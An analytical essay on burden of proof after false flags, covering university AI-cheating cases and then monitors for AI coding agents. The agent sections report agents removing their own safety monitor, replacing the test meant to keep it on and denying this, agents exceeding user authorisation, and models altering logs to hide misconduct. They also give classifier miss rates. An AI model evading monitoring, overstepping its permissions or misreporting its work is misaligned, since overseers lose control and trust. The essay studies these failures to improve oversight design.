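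The complaint that failed shows that a university can make an adequate case without a detector result. The student had not declared any use of AI on the submission form, but told examiners that AI had helped with the dissertation. The OIA noted that the university had also looked at draft notes and at written and spoken replies, and had checked its AI policy.

A Dutch court checked the evidence itself in the case of a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose thesis had AI errors in its reference list. He said ChatGPT had introduced them when he asked it to reorganise the list, and he provided an earlier version without the errors. The university still found fraud, because three sources in the main text were missing from the list and it assumed that AI had invented them. The judge searched for the three sources and found them all, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is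 not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). The student was cleared, but two others lost their cases that summer.

Invented references are easier to verify than a detector score, because anyone can check whether a source exists, whatever the student's writing style. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court pointed to fabricated references when it upheld a master's student's dismissal. But the Groningen case shows that a fake reference may prove only that the student used AI for the reference list.

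### Thousands of cases at one university

Careful review is harder when a university has thousands of cases. According to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. That would be about 1,500 if the internal total were right. ACU would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

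The published figures are hard to reconcile. Broadley also said that AI accounted for about half of confirmed breaches. If only 10 percent of 6,000 referrals concerned other offences, at most about 600 of those could be confirmed breaches, so the total including AI would be at most about 1,200, a fifth of the referrals. Another quarter were dismissed, which would leave more than half with neither outcome. Perhaps many ended in advice or a warning, or investigators changed the charge in some AI cases. The internal total may also be wrong, as ACU says.

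Students told Bergin that they had to prove their innocence. Integrity officers asked for their handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories, a practice that Broadley says has ended. One paramedic student supplied dozens of pages of evidence against a report that marked 84 percent of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked the university for more evidence, it sent the same essay without the highlighting.

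Broadley said Australian Catholic University (ACU) immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. *Introducing SAMMS*, the university's own guidance, warned lecturers that it might return or dismiss poorly evidenced reports. If officers had applied this guidance consistently, the paramedic student should not have needed to answer the accusation.

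ACU took six months to clear a nursing student called Madeleine. Meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this was partly why she missed out on a graduate job. The university told another student that a ten-week wait was within the time allowed, citing the number of referrals and a lack of staff. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

### The universities' case for asking students

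Universities have a good reason to ask students for evidence. An AI-written essay, unlike a copied one, has no source for an investigator to find, and any record of the conversation that produced it is probably in the student's account. Australian Catholic University's staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, acknowledges that evidence may be difficult to find. A university that needed direct proof would catch few students beyond those who confessed or left a chatbot's comments to them in the essay. Honest students would then compete for grades with people who had done much less work.

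The student knows how the essay came about. She can say where she found an example, why she dropped an argument and what help she had. If the rules allow some AI use, she may be the only person who can say which parts it affected. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* points out that a high AI-detection score could reflect use that the student disclosed.

This argument justifies asking the student questions and giving weight to her answers. It does not justify finding against her merely because she has no records, or asking her why a detector flagged the essay, which she has no way to know. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, quotes a student whose hearing consisted of one question, about why their writing might have "come up as AI generated". The university dropped the allegation a week later. A better question would have been how the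 student wrote the assignment.

### Drafts, version history and oral questioning

The main kinds of evidence differ in who holds them and in which honest students cannot provide them:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it costs | Whom it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and drafts | The student | Little to keep, but staff must read them | Students who wrote in one sitting or threw their notes away |
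| Version history | The student, through her writing software | Little to save, but it exposes how she works | Students who worked offline or moved text between programs |
| Search history | The student | A serious loss of privacy | Students who delete it, share a computer or worked from books |
| Earlier work | Mostly the university | Staff time to compare it | New students, and students whose writing has improved or who had a tutor |
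| Oral questioning | Nobody, until it takes place | Time for staff and student | Students who are ill, anxious or less fluent in speech, or who have forgotten the work |

Several of these exclusions applied to students in the cases above. Newby was in his first semester and had worked with tutors, so a change of style was weak evidence against him. The autistic student who complained to the OIA could not attend a panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement. A university that accepts only one kind of evidence will wrongly rule against honest students who cannot supply it.

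Students need no records for oral questioning, but their answers quickly become weaker evidence as time passes. Suppose that a week after submission, 90 percent of honest students can explain their essay well, compared with 40 percent of students who submitted AI text. A poor explanation is then six times as likely from a guilty student as from an honest one, and would raise the probability of misconduct from 45 percent, as in the earlier example of a flag, to about 83 percent. If the shares fall to 60 and 30 percent six months later, a poor explanation would raise the probability only to about 59 percent. The university controls most of the delay, so it should not count the student's forgetting against her. The OIA advises panels to consider how long ago the student completed the work.

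A good explanation is not conclusive either, because a student can study an essay that AI wrote for her. This is harder to hide if she is asked about how she wrote the essay as well as its subject.

The staff time needed depends on which students the university questions. A half-hour meeting with two members of staff takes one hour of staff time, so questioning everyone in ACU's roughly 5,400 alleged AI cases would take about 5,400 hours. Washington State University ran 148,547 assignments through Turnitin in the autumn 2024 semester. Even a five-minute conversation about each would have taken about 12,400 hours.

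Universities can also have students keep evidence before anyone is suspected. If an instructor announces at the start of a course that everyone must write in a program that saves version history, a missing history is stronger evidence of misconduct, because every student knew to keep one. Staff need to read the histories of flagged essays only. However, all students must work under observation, including the great majority whom no detector would flag, and the instructor has to make exceptions for those who cannot work that way.

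### How students and instructors respond

Some students change how they write to avoid being flagged. *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (Maye, 2026) describes a student who began using generative AI only after hearing that features such as em dashes could trigger detectors. She wanted to protect herself from a false accusation, and ended up using the tools that detection was supposed to discourage. This is one student's account, so it does not show how common the reaction is.

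Many students seem to worry about false accusations. In a 2026 YouGov survey for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities, 75 percent of students who used AI said they were stressed about being falsely accused, as did 81 percent of international students. A Studiosity employee gave these figures in a comment on Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*. The company benefits if universities move away from detection.

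Another commenter advertised free software that writers can use to document their work. A student who records herself writing has evidence to show a panel, but she takes on the burden of producing evidence for every essay, even if no one accuses her. As such recordings become common, panels may also grow more suspicious of students who have none.

Instructors disagree about AI detectors. In *A brief update*, Mills explains why she went back to using one. She looks at what students have shared about their writing process and may ask to meet them before she gives a grade. She tells students she will not treat an objection to these methods as a sign of dishonesty. Her students can therefore answer a flag before it affects their grade, although an honest student still has to attend any meeting she asks for.

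Some faculty objected when Washington State University cancelled its detector. A faculty forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, criticises the change for coming mid-semester without warning and describes substantial unauthorised AI use and too little support, particularly in online and writing-heavy courses. Removing a detector ends its false flags, but instructors who rely on instinct instead may also accuse the wrong students, and their error rate is harder to measure than the software's.

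Other instructors want to stop investigating. *Stop investigating, start teaching* (Mandernach, 2026) proposes finding out what students understand instead. Some professors now set handwritten work in class, which avoids arguments about drafts but is hard to arrange for an online course and cannot replace a long research essay. Aformeziem favours oral defences and work submitted in stages, but concedes that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, and thinks this is why universities bought detectors.

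## AI agents blocked or reported by a monitor

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, too many for people to examine each one as closely as a university examines a disputed essay. Software companies therefore leave most of the checking to other AI models. Auto mode, the automatic checking system in Anthropic's Claude Code, blocks flagged actions before they run. OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal agents mostly reports actions after they happen, and people then decide what to do. The burden of a false positive therefore falls on different people in the two systems.

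### Auto mode's two stages

The classifier does not check most of what Claude Code does. The agent may read and search files freely, and it may edit files inside the project because the user can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project folder.

Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in March 2026. It measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went further than the user allowed.

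| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first stage blocked, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It can undo false blocks, but it can also add misses by allowing actions that the first stage was right to block.

If agents take 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage cuts the number of false blocks from about 8,500 to 400 and raises the number of missed dangerous actions from about 7 to 17. That is roughly 780 fewer false blocks for each extra miss. For routine coding this is probably a good trade, because a false block usually does little harm. But wiping a production database could easily do more than 780 times as much harm as a false block. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

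In this example the 400 false blocks would also outnumber the 83 correct ones, even with a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, because so few of the agents' actions are dangerous.

The 17 percent miss rate is less certain than the false-positive rate because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which the classifier missed. The true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

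### Changes since March

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although commands run from scripts still start in manual mode.

Some of the default rules have loosened since March, when they blocked an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an agent can now do this in the repository where the user is working, though the classifier still blocks it from overwriting the branch's history. Dropping a rule that often stops legitimate work reduces false blocks without making the classifier more accurate.

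Other rules have become stricter. The documentation now includes "hard" denials, which users cannot clear even by describing the exact action they want. The default one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable result. These blocks do not appear in the list of recent denials where users can approve a retry, so a user could easily overlook one.

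### Independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues carried out the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. They wrote 128 requests, for tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, that made the user's aim clear but not how far the agent could go. The system blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8 percent) and allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised ones (81 percent), according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The 81 percent figure covers the whole system, including actions that never reached the classifier.

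A newer test found an even higher false-positive rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to Claude Code, Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each product's checker judged its own agent's actions.

| Product | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19 of 52 (37%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
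| Codex | 12 of 116 (10%) | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Qwen Code | 15 of 49 (31%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |

Claude Code blocked 46 percent of the out-of-scope actions and 37 percent of the authorised ones. Of its 30 blocks, 19 were of authorised actions. A block multiplied the odds that an action was out of scope by about 1.25, compared with 40 for a flag from the essay detector in the earlier example.

The gap between 0.4 and 37 percent comes largely from differences in the tasks. Anthropic used its employees' ordinary work, while the benchmark uses requests chosen because they are ambiguous. On a different set of tasks, involving banking and office messages with malicious instructions planted in them, Claude Code blocked about 12 percent of authorised actions.

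Everyday use seems closer to Anthropic's figure. About 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, included a block of any kind. If the classifier blocked 12 percent of harmless actions, more than 10 percent of sessions would include a block even if each had only one checked action, unless many sessions had none. However, Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and Gusto's users may give clearer instructions than most.

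The benchmark also scores the checkers against rules they often had no access to. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files too, and the checker allows it. The benchmark counts this as a miss because only the user's own files were in scope, but the request did not mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

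Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change and where, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's false blocks fell from 42 to 2 percent and its misses from 67 to 8 percent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because the checker's verdict on the same action can vary.) When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

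These are best-case results, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key and a real user would sometimes forget a condition. Still, the user should write these sentences, under the rule that the burden of proof falls on whoever can meet it with the least effort. The user knows what the agent may touch and can say so in a few seconds, while the classifier has to infer it.

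### A session of 500 checked actions

With a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 500 harmless checked actions would have two false blocks on average and an 87 percent chance of at least one. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The table shows how soon, on average, false blocks alone would reach these limits if each action had the same independent chance of being falsely blocked.

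| Harmless actions blocked | False blocks per 500 actions | Actions until the twentieth block | Actions until three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2 | 5,000 | About 16 million |
| 12% | 60 | 167 | About 660 |
| 37% | 185 | 54 | About 30 |

At Anthropic's rate of false blocks, a session of this length would almost never trigger a handover. At 12 percent, the session would reach the total limit about a third of the way through, and automatic checking would end. At 37 percent, three blocks in a row would usually end automatic checking within the first few dozen actions.

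False blocks probably come in clusters, however. An agent that cannot upload a file to one address may try again in a slightly different way, and the classifier may block it again for the same reason. If each false block gave the next action a 50 percent chance of being falsely blocked too, about 39 percent of 500-action sessions would reach three false blocks in a row, even with a starting rate of 0.4 percent.

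Reaching the limit on consecutive blocks is therefore a sign that something keeps going wrong, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the classifier is at fault. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks information. The user can add that destination to a trusted list, which corrects the error for future sessions as well.

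After a handover, the user has to approve commands one by one, the kind of task that the 1,053 paid testers did badly. A handover works better if the user first looks at why the blocks occurred. In the March design, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit.

### OpenAI's reports and pauses

OpenAI's monitors follow a whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result that nobody would approve. But the agent may finish the harmful step before a monitor recognises the pattern.

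An earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system covered 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded version, in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to a series of more capable and expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning.

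OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the concern is first detected, even if everyone met their targets.

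This rule resolves doubt against the flagged party, the reverse of the original rule in Nadia's case, but the institution gathers all the evidence. This suits an agent better than a student because OpenAI already holds the records and the agent loses nothing by waiting. A false positive takes up investigators' time and delays the project. Even if only 5 percent of such alerts were correct, pausing would be worthwhile if the harm it could prevent was at least 19 times the harm it caused.

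OpenAI also supplies the computing for the monitoring, which it estimates at about 20 percent of what the monitored models use. It does not give a false-positive rate in this account, so outsiders cannot tell how often its staff pause harmless work.

Humans respond quickly only to alerts that the system rates as serious enough. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents had weakened its safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work. According to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), neither case was rated P0, the highest severity level and the only one that pages the security team immediately. Neither run stopped automatically. In the first case the monitor kept recording its findings, but no alerts reached a human.

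OpenAI responded partly by checking more actions in advance. It already required an automatic reviewer, similar to auto mode, for all internal use of Codex, and it has now instructed that reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring.

### Who deals with a false positive

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for hours or days. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and can let it continue if the alert was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

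When a monitor flags an agent that an outside company has built on OpenAI's models, the company has to use its own records to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The alert may give only a category of concern, or no reason at all. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent disobeyed instructions. Even so, the system can stop the conversation, and there is no general way to resume it. Stopping the conversation also does not undo anything the agent has already done.

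| Monitor | What a false positive does | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocks one action | The agent looks for another way, and the user can authorise a retry |
| OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions | Pauses the session | The user inspects the work and lets it continue |
| OpenAI's highest-priority internal alerts | Brings in staff, who pause the work unless they can clear it | Three teams investigate while the project waits |
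| OpenAI's monitoring for outside companies | Can stop a conversation for good | The company investigates and probably starts again |

Of these measures, blocking an action before it happens harms an innocent party least because it affects only that action. Stopping a whole session should require stronger evidence or come with a quicker review, since a false positive can waste hours of work. OpenAI's rule for outside companies is the hardest to defend because it imposes the largest loss on them and gives them little information to show that the flag was wrong.

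An agent that is wrongly blocked may leave the problem to its user instead of finding another way. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code tried to reach an address that refused it. In all 15 runs, it stopped and reported the refusal without trying an available workaround. This is good conduct if the refusal is right, but if it is wrong, the user has to sort it out. A better-behaved agent can therefore leave more of the burden of false positives to its user.

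### Whether to hear the agent

An agent may have evidence that would clear it but that the monitor doesn't receive. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent finds in a list of jobs that only one, job 4172, belongs to the user. The classifier in auto mode receives the command to cancel job 4172 but not the list, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it cannot determine whether the agent found the job number or made it up. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent has no way to show it the list.

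After a block, Claude Code sometimes asks the user directly for permission and can explain why it thinks the action is safe. The user then has to judge whether the explanation is true.

A blocked agent's explanation may be weak evidence. Suppose agents say "the user approved this" in 95 percent of cases where the user did approve and 80 percent of cases where the user did not. The statement then multiplies the odds of approval by only about 1.2. A classifier that treated it as proof would let through 80 percent of unapproved actions.

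The second of OpenAI's October cases shows how misleading an agent's account of its own actions can be. A user asked an agent running on the model GPT-6 Astra to move a program to a new setup without changing the user's existing tools. The agent removed the program's safety monitor, then told the user that the work was done and didn't mention the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. OpenAI discovered the case on 6 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, but does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

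*The Agent Knew* (2026) describes another false account, given by an agent in a simulated company. The agent shut down a group of computers it had been told to leave running. It asked for permission only afterwards, and was refused. In its final report, it denied having shut them down, but the simulation's log recorded that it had.

The two examples show that a reviewer should not clear an agent based only on its own account, whether the false statement was deliberate or a mistake. They are too few to show how often agents give false accounts.

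Anthropic's classifier normally sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When it saw only the agent's commands, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### Evidence that others can check

The facts an agent relies on are often available from sources other than the agent. Yang and colleagues had nine AI models judge the same recorded actions with and without additional facts, including the output of earlier commands and current details such as who owned a file. With the original, vague requests, the additional facts cut false blocks from 25 to 16 percent, but the share of out-of-scope actions the models allowed barely changed, from 58 to 59 percent. When the requests also stated what the agent was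 permitted to do, the facts cut that share from 9 to 1 percent.

Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps a checker only if it has also been told to protect colleagues' files. Neither the fact nor the rule has to come from the agent's account of itself.

Anthropic added the agent's explanations as well as the tools' output, which may be why its result seems to conflict with this one. The effect also depends on the model. Without a stated rule, the extra facts reduced Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate from 80 to 56 percent but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 36 to 53 percent. An institution would need to test its own checker before giving it more to read. Anthropic leaves out tool output mainly because it can contain malicious instructions from outsiders.

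A reasonable compromise would let the agent say where the evidence is and have the checker examine it directly. To cancel job 4172, for example, the agent could point to the list of jobs, and the checker could confirm the owner there. Two products already let the checker learn relevant facts without trusting the agent's description of them. Codex's checker can run read-only queries, and Claude Code's classifier now receives the current state of a repository before judging commands that might destroy unsaved work.

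The records have to be kept where the agent can't alter or delete them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some of its models had tried to conceal misconduct by deleting or altering records of their actions. A log that the agent can edit is little better as evidence than the agent's own account. Automated tests need the same protection. In the October case, the agent had also replaced the test that was supposed to guarantee that monitoring stayed on.

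The user's instructions are good evidence only in their original form. An agent often delegates part of a task to another agent, which then treats the first agent's instructions as the user's. Zorz describes how this contributed to the October case. The GPT-6 Astra agent had been told never to disable the monitor, but it passed on a looser version of this instruction, which both agents then read as permission to remove the monitor. Anthropic's classifier checks instructions when an agent delegates them, while it can still compare them with the user's own words.

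These reasons for and against hearing an agent all concern whether its account helps people reach the right decision. They would apply even if the agent had no interests of its own, and none of these designs gives the agent a right to be heard for its own sake.

### Appeals in audits of AI research

People can also be flagged because of work that AI did for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether researchers at AI companies understand the code and experiments that agents produce for them. Auditors would choose a piece of work, study it and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer.

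If nobody on the team could explain an important part of the work, the work would fail the audit. The company would have to pause the release of every system that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. The researchers would face no disciplinary action.

Before publishing a report, the auditors would show the team a draft and consider corrections. The team or its managers could then appeal to a review board, but the AI that did the work could not. The restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. A team that failed to attend the audit meeting in time would face the same restrictions until the meeting took place.

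Keeping the restrictions during an appeal is easier to justify here than stopping a family's benefits during one. A company can usually survive a delayed release but may be unable to undo the effects of releasing a system nobody understood. It also has the money and staff to prepare an appeal. The board should still have a deadline, because it would lose nothing by taking its time.

Bodkin and colleagues want the board to rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a team that had more time could study the work and pass a second test. For the same reason, they want auditors to keep recordings or minutes in a tamper-proof system. A researcher's improved answers a month later would show only what she had learned since, whereas late evidence in a student's appeal, such as dated drafts, may show what happened at the time. Relying on the record is a weakness if the auditors asked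 poor questions, because the record will then contain poor evidence. In that case, the board could order a new audit by a different team.

The appeal matters more than the proposal's statistics might suggest, because they don't cover false positives. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. But if auditors wrongly failed 5 percent of teams that understood their work, 17 audits of such teams would have a 58 percent chance of producing at least one wrongful failure. A company whose researchers all understood their work could therefore expect to have a release held up by mistake in more than half of such rounds, until the board decided.
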